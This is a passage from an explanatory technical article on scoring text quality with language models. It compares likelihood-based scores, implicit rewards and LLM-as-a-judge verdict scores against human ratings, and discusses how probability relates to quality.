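The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings of factual consistency. FRANK is another collection of rated summaries. CoP and HaRiM are earlier metrics that also measure changes in probability, and CoP uses the third comparison above. In this table, both metrics run on the same BART model as BARTScore.

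| Dataset | BARTScore | CoP | HaRiM | FFLM | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS, CNN | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.674 | 0.723 | n/a |
| QAGS, XSUM | 0.080 | 0.266 | 0.158 | 0.283 | n/a |
| FRANK, CNN | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.610 | 0.622 | 0.500 |
| FRANK, XSUM | 0.174 | 0.228 | 0.148 | 0.270 | 0.340 |
| SummEval | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.427 | 0.563 | 0.490 |

(The BARTScore values for QAGS are lower than those Yuan and colleagues reported.)

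BARTScore, CoP and HaRiM all use the same evaluator, so comparing them gives the cleanest test of whether subtracting a baseline helps. It usually did, but CoP did slightly worse than BARTScore on SummEval, and HaRiM did worse than BARTScore on the XSUM half of FRANK. QAGS has only one summary per article, so part of the gain there may come from making scores more comparable across articles rather than from detecting errors better.

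FFLM beat BARTScore on all five datasets, but it also used a different, larger model. On SummEval, switching CoP from BART to LLaMA raised its correlation from 0.236 to 0.551. FFLM's full combination was only 0.012 higher.

Jia and colleagues also tested whether FFLM could sort summaries into consistent and inconsistent ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally and is 50% for guessing. FFLM beat the ChatGPT of the time on five of six datasets, scoring between 61.5% and 84.4%. On the sixth, which uses XSUM summaries, it scored only 58.9%. For this test, they chose the weights of FFLM's three comparisons using labelled examples from each dataset, so the method relied partly on human judgments.

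### The implicit reward: subtracting the parent model

The methods so far change what the evaluator reads. Another approach keeps the text the same and subtracts the score from a second model.

Developers often tune a language model so that its replies earn a higher reward, a number that stands for human approval. To stop the model from drifting too far, they also penalise differences from the untuned parent model. Under ideal training, the tuned model's probability for each reply is the parent's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging gives the reward:

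r(x, y) = β log [p_tuned(y | x) / p_parent(y | x)] + c(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt x, so it does not affect the ranking of replies to the same prompt. The ratio is called an implicit reward because nobody has to train a separate model to produce it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalist Reward Models* that such a reward can be extracted from a model tuned by direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

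Suppose reply A has a log-probability of −40 under the parent model and −37 under the tuned model, while reply B has −30 and −31. B scores higher under the tuned model alone. But tuning made A about 20 times as probable and B less probable, so A scores higher on the ratio. The same formula implies that, of two replies equally probable under the tuned model, the one with the higher reward is less probable under the parent.

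The ratio is a sound measure of reward only if training came close to its ideal result and the reward reflected the quality being evaluated. It also captures everything else that tuning changed. If raters liked long replies with bullet points, the ratio will be higher for such replies. Implicit rewards tend to rely more on superficial wording than separately trained reward models do, and to work less well on unfamiliar kinds of text. Computing an implicit reward requires the log-probabilities of both models.

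### A reward without a parent model

Li and colleagues argue that any model trained to predict the next token contains a usable reward. They treat writing as a series of decisions in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. Inverse reinforcement learning takes an expert's actions and finds the rewards that would make them the best choices.

Their proof shows that one form of this problem has the same solution as ordinary next-token training. The numbers that a model produces before softmax therefore already contain a reward for each token:

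r(token) = α log p(token) + V(text before it) − V(text after it)

V measures the future reward expected from a given state, and α is a scaling constant. When we add up the rewards over a whole reply, every V except the first cancels, leaving α log p(y | x) + V(x). Since V(x) is the same for all replies to one prompt, in this theory the reward ranks those replies exactly as their summed log-probability does. The proof offers a justification for the likelihood score rather than a new metric.

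That justification assumes that the training texts came from an expert whose choices were nearly optimal for the true reward, which is close to assuming that good text is probable. Li and colleagues say that a reply common in the training data gets a higher reward. The model may therefore reward a falsehood that is common in the data, and they list the reinforcement of such errors as a limitation.

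They also prove that the model's preferences between two replies can differ from the expert's by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the reply in tokens and ε is the largest gap between the model's and the expert's log-probabilities for any token. The largest possible difference is 1. With α = 1 and a gap of only 0.01, the limit reaches 1 at 200 tokens, so the result guarantees nothing for longer replies.

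The score they tested differs slightly from the one in the proof because it gives each successive token less weight, on the grounds that early tokens influence later ones. On RM-Bench, a collection of prompts with a better and a worse reply, the weight starts at 1 and shrinks by 7% per token until it reaches 0.03, after about 49 tokens. In a 300-token reply, the first 49 tokens carry about two thirds of the total weight, so an error near the end is even easier to miss than in a plain average. The unequal weights also mean that the V terms no longer cancel.

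Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the evaluator, this score chose the better reply 70.2% of the time. The best separately trained reward model in the comparison reached 70.1%, and asking the same Qwen model for a yes-or-no verdict gave 64.6%. The average hides large differences:

| RM-Bench category | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Safety | 91.2% |
| Chat | 84.7% |
| Mathematics | 56.7% |
| Code | 53.2% |
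| Hard pairs, all subjects | 49.4% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the score was almost useless for code and no better than chance on the hard pairs. In mathematics and code, a single wrong token can make a long answer wrong. The evaluator had already been tuned to follow instructions, so the good results for chat and safety don't show what next-token training provides by itself.

A second experiment gives more evidence on the third assumption, that the conditioning text directs the score. Li and colleagues used a dataset with different preferred answers for four fields, such as academia and entertainment, and wrote a prompt for each field. Each prompt did best on its own field. On academic preferences, accuracy was 76.9% with the academic prompt and 30.4% with the entertainment prompt.

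This effect is much stronger than that of GPTScore's instructions. It fits the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, because an answer written for academics makes it easy to guess that the prompt asked for one. The experiment shows that a prompt can direct a likelihood score towards a recognisable kind of answer, but it did not test separate aspects of quality, such as coherence and accuracy.

### Training the evaluator on good and bad text

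Subtracting a baseline leaves the evaluator unchanged, whereas *T5Score* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) trains it to tell better texts from worse ones. Ordinary training only teaches a model to predict its training texts, none of which are marked as bad. The released *T5Score* program can train an evaluator this way on parallel texts, such as paraphrases, and also on paired examples with human judgments. The second kind of training can teach the evaluator to give the better text a higher score even when the worse one was originally more probable. This addresses the competence problem more directly than a fixed baseline does, but only for the kinds of error in the rated examples, and it brings back the need for human ratings.

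## Asking the evaluator for a verdict instead

We can also show the evaluator the candidate and ask a question about it, such as "Is this summary consistent with the article?" The verdict score comes from the answer, or from the probabilities of the possible answers, rather than from the probabilities of the candidate's tokens. Many papers call this method "LLM-as-a-judge", and it has largely replaced likelihood scoring.

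A likelihood score measures the probability the evaluator assigns to the candidate itself, while a verdict score measures the probability it assigns to a favorable verdict on the candidate. In the bridge example, the summary with the false word "cracks" got a better likelihood score than the one with the true word "falcons". If the question is whether the article supports each summary, the same evaluator might give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the falcons summary and 0.2 for the cracks summary. The evaluator now has to check the unusual word against the article rather than predict it.

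### From an answer to a score

The simplest question has a yes-or-no answer. Several tokens can express each answer, such as "Yes" and "yes", so the program adds up their probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) then divides by the total for both answers:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the forms of "Yes" have a total probability of 0.6, those of "No" have 0.2, and other tokens share the rest, the score is 0.75. Recording only the answer would lose most of the information needed for ranking, because candidates with scores of 0.55 and 0.95 would both usually get a "Yes".

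The same method works for images. VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), gives a model an image and asks whether the image shows what the caption describes. The probability the model assigns to "Yes" measures how well the two match. *DEPICT* (2026), another image metric, uses VQAScore's original question as one of its components.

G-Eval asks for a rating, usually from 1 to 5. Its prompt describes the task and defines the aspect. From this description, the model writes a list of evaluation steps, which become part of the prompt. The evaluator then reads the source and the candidate and fills in a form that ends with the name of the aspect. The program multiplies each possible rating by its probability and adds up the results:

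score = ∑ᵢ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If the rating 4 has a probability of 0.6, and 3 and 2 have 0.2 each, the score is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4. Liu and colleagues introduced this weighted average because models nearly always write whole numbers and often use one of them more than the rest, which gives many candidates the same score.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses the same calculation, with the letters A to T standing for the ratings 20 to 1. It scored 104,160 answers to competition mathematics problems without showing the evaluator, Qwen3.6, the correct solution. A randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 87% of the time. Among answers that a Qwen model had written, the figure was 74%.

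The program can also just take the number the model writes. This works with any model, including the many commercial ones that give no access to probabilities. GPT-4 gave no access to them when Liu and colleagues tested it, so they had it rate each summary 20 times and used the frequency of each rating as its probability.

### G-Eval against GPTScore and BARTScore

Liu and colleagues compared the metrics on SummEval. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings, calculated within each article.

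| Metric | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.385 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-003 | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
| G-Eval, text-davinci-003 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| The same, most probable rating only | 0.359 | 0.361 | 0.339 | 0.327 | 0.346 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

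G-Eval with GPT-4 was clearly the best. But on text-davinci-003, the one model used for both methods, G-Eval's average was slightly lower than GPTScore's. G-Eval was ahead on three aspects by at most 0.021 and behind on factual consistency by 0.063. So most of its lead appeared only with the stronger model. This comparison is imperfect because the GPTScore values come from the *GPTScore* paper, which used a sample of only 40 items.

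Using a stronger model greatly improved G-Eval's verdict score, though it does not necessarily improve a likelihood score, as the GPTScore results for coherence showed. The gain was largest on the XSUM half of QAGS, where BARTScore had been weakest. G-Eval's Pearson correlation there was 0.211 with text-davinci-003 and 0.558 with GPT-4, compared with 0.184 for BARTScore. On the CNN half, BARTScore's 0.735 was still higher than G-Eval's 0.631 with GPT-4.

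### Explicit and implicit scores

*Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of verdict. The explicit score is a number from 0 to 100 that ChatGPT writes. The implicit score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a text is good. It is not a likelihood score, because it measures the probability of the answer rather than of the text being evaluated.

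The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings. The SummEval row averages four aspects over a sample of 20 articles.

| Test | BARTScore, best version | Implicit score, text-davinci-003 | Explicit score, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.377 | 0.384 | 0.402 |
| Short stories | 0.064 | 0.379 | 0.499 |
| Paraphrases | 0.276 | 0.444 | 0.465 |
| Whole conversations, overall quality | n/a | 0.580 | 0.542 |

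Chen and colleagues concluded that explicit scores were generally the best and most stable choice. But ChatGPT's probabilities were not available, so the implicit scores had to come from another model, and the experiment cannot show whether the type of score or the model made the difference. They also attribute the implicit scores' lower Spearman correlation to their narrow range, which is a weak explanation because Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores. On the stories that human raters had scored most similarly, the implicit score agreed with the raters better than the explicit score did.

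In *GPTScore*, the yes/no procedure for dialogue did far worse with text-davinci-003 than with the older text-davinci-001. In Chen and colleagues' conversation test, the newer model did better, averaging a correlation of 0.50 over ten ratings, compared with 0.40 for the older one. GPTScore's poor result therefore probably came from its prompt, not from a general fault in the newer model's yes/no probabilities.

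### The average rating and the most probable one

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests how best to turn the probabilities of the ratings, called the judgment distribution, into a score. The usual score is the distribution's mode, the most probable rating, while G-Eval uses its mean.

Suppose an evaluator rates two replies. For the first, it gives a probability of 0.6 to the rating 4 and 0.2 each to 3 and 2. For the second, it gives 0.6 to 4 and 0.4 to 5. The replies tie at 4 if each is scored by its most probable rating (the mode), but the second scores higher, 4.4 to 3.4, if each is scored by its mean rating. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested both methods on pairs of replies in which people had marked one as better, and the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

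They also tested whether the evaluator should explain its reasoning before giving the rating. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, when the evaluator rated each reply separately from 1 to 9. Ties count as half correct.

| Evaluator | Mode, reasoning first | Mean, reasoning first | Mode, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
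| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Every evaluator did best when it gave no reasoning and its score was the mean of its distribution over ratings. After writing an explanation, a model usually puts nearly all the probability on the rating that fits the explanation, so the mean carries little more information than the mode. For GPT-4o, explaining first reduced the typical spread of the distribution from about 10% of the scale to 4%.

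Reasoning did help the smaller models choose the better of two replies. Without it, Prometheus 2's accuracy on another dataset, MT-Bench, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. The models in these tests reasoned only in a brief explanation, so the results may not apply to newer models that reason at length before answering.

Putting the rating first also saves computation. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter judge agreed better with people when it gave the score before the explanation. Since the program needed only the score, each judgment took 10 generated tokens instead of about 150.

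When probabilities are unavailable, repeated sampling is a poor substitute. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) scored summaries by comparing each one with synthetic summaries of known quality. With one sampled answer per comparison, the average correlation on SummEval was 0.09. It rose to 0.21 with ten samples and 0.36 with a thousand, while reading the probabilities once gave 0.37.

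Asking the model to state its own probabilities can make its scores agree less with expert assessments. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o mini grade 96,800 journal articles on a four-point scale. Weighting the grades by their token probabilities slightly improved the correlation with expert assessments of the departments that submitted the articles. Asking the model for a table of percentages, one for each grade, substantially lowered the correlation.

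### What the evaluator now has to do well

A verdict score doesn't include the probabilities of the candidate's tokens, so a rare surname doesn't directly lower it and predictable padding doesn't directly raise it. The evaluator also rates 20-word and 200-word summaries on the same scale. But the score assumes that the evaluator interprets the criterion correctly and reports its judgment consistently. Even GPT-4 was not fully reliable at interpreting criteria, since its ratings of one aspect fell when Hu and colleagues damaged another.

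Length and wording can still affect the verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar, which contains pairs in which the answer that looks better is worse. The judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is below chance, even though each judge saw every pair in both orders.

Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on the same judges. It agreed with the human labels 84.6% of the time. A preference for shorter answers could explain much of this success, since always choosing the shorter answer in this dataset is right 79.9% of the time. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a control trained on shuffled labels. The models' activations therefore contained some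 information needed for a correct judgment that was not reflected in their verdicts.

The verdicts were right 62.5% of the time and the probe 72.1%, averaged over eight datasets of paired answers. The probe had no advantage on two tasks in which the judge rated one answer at a time against a rubric. A probe is also much less convenient than asking for a verdict, because it needs human labels for training and access to the model's activations.

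Consistency is a problem even when the evaluator interprets the criterion well. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) had 12 judges rate the same replies ten times with random sampling. Even the most stable judges gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time, and some did so less than half the time. Ties were also frequent, and on a five-point scale Llama 3 70B gave both replies the same rating in 42.5% of pairs. Using the probabilities removed the randomness and almost all the ties, and raised average accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points.

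The best way to turn the probabilities into a score depends on how people will use it. Girrbach and colleagues found that the probability of "Yes" was good at picking the better of two replies. But most of its values were close to 0 or 1, so it had a lower Pearson correlation with human ratings on a five-point scale than the weighted average did.

The choice of scale also affects the ratings. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers by the same criteria on 13 numerical scales, then converted all the ratings to a 0-to-100 scale. Of the converted ratings, 14.2% differed from those given on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs.

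Several of the scales were unusual, such as 0.74 to 1.48, but ratings also differed between ordinary scales. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 on the scale of 0 to 5 and 93.3 on the scale of 0 to 100. On a test of following instructions, 24.2% of ratings differed by more than 10 points between those two scales. Because some ratings moved far more than others, changing the scale can also change which candidate ranks higher. On tasks that call for judgment, 19.9% of ratings moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers.

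*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that other changes to the prompt also shifted the scores of every judge tested, though stronger judges' scores usually shifted less. Judges gave some ratings disproportionately often. Mistral Small, for example, gave more 4s than people did.

For these reasons, *JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends reporting the range of the scale, how the program extracted the score, and whether it used probabilities or the written rating. It combines several judges' ratings into one score. Adding probability-weighted ratings to the written ones raised the average correlation from 0.263 to 0.367.

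### Where likelihood scores still win

Few experiments compare likelihood and verdict scores on the same model. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) does this for Flan-T5, and the results from *GPTScore*, Liu and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues allow a rough comparison for two versions of GPT-3. The table shows Spearman correlations averaged over the four SummEval aspects.

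| Evaluator | Likelihood (GPTScore) | Written rating | G-Eval | Probability of "Yes" | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 0.418 | 0.134 | 0.183 | n/a | 0.439 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 0.415 | 0.052 | 0.263 | n/a | 0.388 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.407 | n/a | n/a | 0.052 | n/a |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.417 | n/a | 0.401 | 0.384 | n/a |

The studies used different samples of articles, so small gaps mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. Three of these evaluators produced useful likelihood scores but could hardly rate a summary or answer a yes/no question about it. Likelihood scoring relies on predicting text, which every language model learns to do. Rating a text is a separate skill, and Liusie and colleagues suggest that it appears only in larger models.

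The last column suggests that part of the difficulty is putting quality on a scale. The Flan-T5 models did well at choosing the better of two summaries. But judging every pair of an article's 16 summaries in both orders takes 240 comparisons instead of 16 ratings. The order also affects the choice. One model chose the first summary in only 13% of its fluency comparisons, when an unbiased model would have chosen it half the time.

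Newer models of a similar size are better at giving ratings. Lawrence and colleagues report average correlations on SummEval of 0.27 for G-Eval with Mistral 7B and 0.32 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.30 for GPTScore. On stories, G-Eval reached 0.33 and 0.38 with these models, compared with 0.18 for GPTScore. Their table does not name GPTScore's evaluator, so a difference in models may account for part of the gap. Among small evaluators, likelihood scores now seem to have an advantage only with very small or old models, and on tasks such as summarisation, where the source strongly constrains the candidate.

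Likelihood can also better reveal what a model knows about language. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that the probabilities models assigned to text were a better guide to their linguistic knowledge than their answers to questions about language. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) reports that Llama 2 70B assigned a higher probability to the correct response than to the incorrect one on every item, far better performance than earlier yes/no questions had suggested.

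That advantage can disappear when the texts differ in many ways. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) studied general statements such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria". The models' own answers matched people's judgments of these statements better than log-probabilities did. This is probably because the statements use different words, and word length and frequency also affect log-probabilities.

The probability of "Yes" and a weighted average computed directly from the probabilities of the ratings are both deterministic and take little compute. Likelihood scores are often recommended for the same reasons, but they clearly take less compute only when they allow a much smaller evaluator. BART has about a twentieth as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter judge, which can matter when scoring millions of short summaries.

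## Whether better text is more probable

A likelihood score is useful only if the better of two texts is usually the more probable one. This is the first of the five assumptions, and it holds best for very improbable texts, which are often bad. A very high probability is not a reliable sign of a good text.

### What a low probability reveals

Training on human writing raises the probability of sentences like those people write. Since probabilities must add up to 1, it also lowers the probability of other text. People seldom write "The bridge close Monday after inspectors finds cracks", and a summary of an article about a bridge seldom discusses football. A well-trained evaluator should therefore give low scores to both the ungrammatical sentence and the off-topic summary.

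Human ratings of single sentences support this. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* describes experiments in which Lau and colleagues had people rate how acceptable sentences were. BERT and XLNet, two early transformers that use the words on both sides of a token, predicted the ratings best, with Pearson correlations of 0.70 to 0.74.

A low probability can also be a sign that an answer is wrong. In an experiment for *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), a small Qwen model wrote 100 answers to each of 1,500 problems in mathematics and reasoning. A rule then accepted every answer above a certain log-probability and rejected the rest. Raising the cut-off towards −2.5 quickly made the rule more accurate, because the least probable answers were mostly wrong. Between −2.5 and −1.0, accuracy rose little further. Above −1.0 it fell, because the rule now rejected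 many correct answers that had only a moderate probability, so the fall doesn't mean that the most probable answers were worse. The paper concludes that it is better to use probability to filter out bad answers than to maximise it.

Probability is imperfect even as a filter. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested whether suitable next tokens rank above unsuitable ones. They added each possible token to an unfinished text, let the model complete it, and had another model judge the result. In a story task with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, unsuitable tokens appeared near the top of the ranking, while suitable ones were scattered far down. Larger models did only slightly better.

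### Why the most probable text is often poor

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) cites two findings as evidence that quality does not keep rising with probability. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found that the most probable translation under a model was often the empty string. Holtzman and colleagues (2020) found that searching for highly probable text produces dull, generic prose in open-ended tasks.

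An empty translation can be more probable than a good one. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. The whole translation then has a probability of about one in a million. The empty translation consists only of the marker that ends a text. If the model gives that marker a probability of one in 100,000 at the start, the empty translation is about ten times as probable as the good one.

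Averaging over tokens prevents this failure. The empty translation's average log-probability is −11.5, far below the good translation's −0.69. But averaging doesn't stop dull text from scoring well, because stock phrases and repetition also have a high average probability.

Meister and colleagues use a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to explain the general problem. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet nobody expects to see it, because there are more than 10²⁸ such mixed sequences. Similarly, each good story has a tiny probability, but there are a great many of them.

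*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) defines a typical text as one that is not much more or less probable than an average sample from the model. The most probable text is not typical unless the model puts nearly all its probability on that text. This suggests that "more probable is better" is a safer rule in translation, where the source determines most of the content, than in storytelling, though the empty translations show that it can fail in translation too.

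Text quality rises with probability up to a point and then falls, forming an inverted U. Meister and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted human ratings of stories against the stories' average log-probability.

### The entropy hypothesis

Meister and colleagues also propose where the peak should be. They measure a text's information content, which is its log-probability with the sign reversed, −log q(y). A surprising text has a high information content and a predictable one a low information content. The model's entropy is the average information content of texts drawn from it at random:

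H(q) = −∑ q(y) log q(y)

Their hypothesis is that people find a text human-like when its information content is close to the entropy of human language:

H − ε ≤ −log q(y) ≤ H + ε

The argument is that people use language to pass on information efficiently. Text is boring if it carries too little information and hard to process if it carries too much. If a model imitates human language well, its entropy can be used to estimate the entropy of human language.

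To test this, Meister and colleagues had GPT-2 write stories and BART write summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. They used seven decoding methods, which are ways of turning next-token probabilities into text:

- **Greedy search** always takes the most probable token.
- **Beam search** keeps several probable partial texts at once, here 5 or 10.
- **Diverse beam search** does the same but pushes the partial texts to differ.
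- **Ancestral sampling** draws each token at random according to its probability.
- **Top-k sampling** draws only from the k most probable tokens, here 30.
- **Nucleus sampling** draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a given total, here 0.85.
- **Minimum Bayes risk decoding** draws several samples, here 32, and chooses the one most similar to the others on average.

Five people rated 200 examples for each method and task on a scale from 0 to 7. They judged the stories for fluency and naturalness, and the summaries for quality and accuracy. They also rated a human-written reference for each prompt or article. The reference came first in 47% of cases and tied for first in another 16%.

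For each prompt or article, the researchers drew 100 random samples from the model to estimate its entropy. They set ε to one standard deviation of the samples' information content. In the main results, which concern the stories, the references and the best-rated machine stories clustered around the entropy. The worst-rated stories tended to have far less information, meaning they were too probable. The same trends appeared after dividing information content by length.

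Two statistical tests supported the hypothesis. In the first, the reference and the three best-rated machine stories for each prompt were significantly more likely than random samples from the model to fall within one standard deviation of the entropy. In the second, stories inside this range had a higher average rating than stories outside it (p < 0.001).

The evidence is good only for the side of the inverted U where text is too probable. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts had more information than the range allows, because nearly all the decoding methods favour probable text. For the improbable side, Meister and colleagues rely on the common observation that extremely improbable text is usually incoherent. The decoding method may also be a confounder, since most of the overly probable stories probably came from search methods such as beam search, which may have other faults.

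### Scoring by distance from a typical value

If the hypothesis is right, a metric should reward closeness to a typical value instead of high probability:

score(y) = −| −log p(y | x) − H(x) |

Here H(x) is the evaluator's entropy for source x. Suppose it is 40 for a story prompt, and three candidates have information contents of 15, 42 and 70. A likelihood score ranks the candidate with 15 first. The distance score ranks the candidate with 42 first, because it is 2 away from the entropy, while the others are 25 and 30 away.

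This approach requires an entropy estimate for every source. At 100 samples per article, SummEval's 100 articles would take 10,000 generated summaries to score only 1,600. A typical value also doesn't guarantee quality. Random samples from the evaluator are usually typical by definition, even when they are incoherent, and a text can reach the right total by combining repetitive passages with bizarre ones. Meister and colleagues themselves treat being human-like as necessary but not sufficient for high quality.

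More recently, *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) found that people rated more probable text slightly worse or about the same. A Qwen model continued 50 news and encyclopedia passages with five decoding methods, and two people rated the overall quality of the 250 continuations from 1 to 5. The continuations' average log-probabilities under a separate model, OPT-2.7B, had a Spearman correlation of −0.226 with one person's ratings and −0.053 with the other's.

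Garcés Arias also measured how closely each text resembled human writing in its average log-probability and its lack of repeated word sequences. The program tracks both values through the text, then compares either their averages or their variation with those of thousands of human texts. A text scores well if its combination of values is common among the human texts. The table shows Spearman correlations with the average of the two raters' scores.

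| Score | Full text (250 texts) | First 64 tokens (200 texts) | First 128 tokens (115 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to human texts, averages | 0.409 | 0.128 | 0.296 |
| Resemblance to human texts, variation | 0.598 | 0.338 | 0.571 |
| Lack of repetition alone | 0.511 | 0.388 | 0.547 |

Resemblance to human writing predicted the ratings better than high probability did, which fits the entropy hypothesis. But lack of repetition alone predicted them about as well, so a typical log-probability may have contributed little. Adjusted for differences between the decoding methods, the correlation for averages was −0.024 at 64 tokens and 0.180 at 128. The correlations for the variation score were higher, at 0.298 and 0.531.

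The study is small, and its two raters agreed only moderately, with a Spearman correlation of 0.529. The results for fixed lengths are more trustworthy than those for full texts, because the full-text scores came from stored measurements with incomplete documentation.

### A trade-off in tuned models

Developers now tune most models on human preferences. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, show that average probability and average quality can move in opposite directions in text from such models. They measure probability under the original, untuned model and use the reward as the measure of quality.

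The argument has four steps:

1. As with the implicit reward, ideal training reweights the original model by the reward: p₊(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Here β again sets the penalty for drifting from the original model, and Z is a constant.
2. Taking logarithms gives log p₊(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.
3. Draw N texts from the tuned model and average both sides. In a large sample, the average of log p₊(y) is close to −H₊, where H₊ is the tuned model's entropy. The chance that it misses by ε or more is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of log p₊(y).
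4. Therefore, with high probability, (average log p) + (average r)/β ≈ log Z − H₊.

The right-hand side is a constant, so if one large sample has an average log-probability one point lower than another's, its average reward should be higher by β.

The relation between single texts can still run the other way. Take two invented samples of three texts each, with β = 0.1:

| Sample | Log-probabilities | Rewards | Average log-probability | Average reward |
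|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −80, −50, −20 | 1, 4, 7 | −50 | 4 |
| B | −90, −60, −30 | 2, 5, 8 | −60 | 5 |

Within each sample, the more probable text always has the higher reward, and over all six texts, the correlation between log-probability and reward is 0.92. Yet sample B has the lower average log-probability and the higher average reward. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Both samples satisfy the formula, since −50 + 4/0.1 and −60 + 5/0.1 both equal −10.

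Tan and colleagues found the reversal in two experiments, one using a toy model with 1,000 artificial strings and the other using a version of Llama 2 7B tuned to be helpful. The Llama model generated two replies to each of 1,000 prompts under 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. The table shows how log-probability under the original model correlated with reward.

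| Experiment | Single texts (Spearman) | Sample averages (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 0.43 | −0.92 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.38 | −0.93 |

Replies generated at higher temperatures had a lower average log-probability but a higher average reward. Choosing the temperature with the highest average log-probability would therefore have led to a lower average reward, even though the score was somewhat useful for single replies.

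The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. If we draw many large samples with the same settings, both averages stay close to fixed values, and the small remaining variation follows the relation between single texts. The trade-off can appear only between samples whose average probabilities differ for some other reason, such as temperature. But changing the temperature also changes the entropy, and therefore the supposed constant. The negative correlation for Llama 2 is therefore mainly an empirical finding. It also rests on less data than it seems to, because Tan and colleagues produced 50,000 pairs of averages by resampling the replies from 25 settings.

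Quality in these experiments is the score of the reward model used in the tuning, so they provide no direct evidence about human ratings.

### Choosing among candidates for one source

People disagree about how probability relates to quality partly because they treat different questions as one. A score may help choose among candidates for the same source but still fail to rank systems or to separate texts that are all good.

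The evidence is most favourable for choosing among candidates. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that people had rated equally correct. They modelled the human rating of helpfulness as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + noise

where r_true is the response's real usefulness and p is the probability under a base model, one without any tuning. A positive α means that people prefer more probable responses when usefulness is the same. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both highly significant. If the model works on the usual scale for such comparisons, a response whose average log-probability is 0.5 higher would win about 57% of the time.

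Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards familiar text, and they cite psychological research showing that people like what is easy to process. The more probable responses may instead have been better in ways that correctness doesn't cover, such as clarity. Agreement with human ratings cannot show which explanation is right, because a metric that shares the raters' bias will agree with them more. A bias towards familiar text could also explain the positive correlation for single replies in Tan and colleagues' experiment, since reward models learn from human choices.

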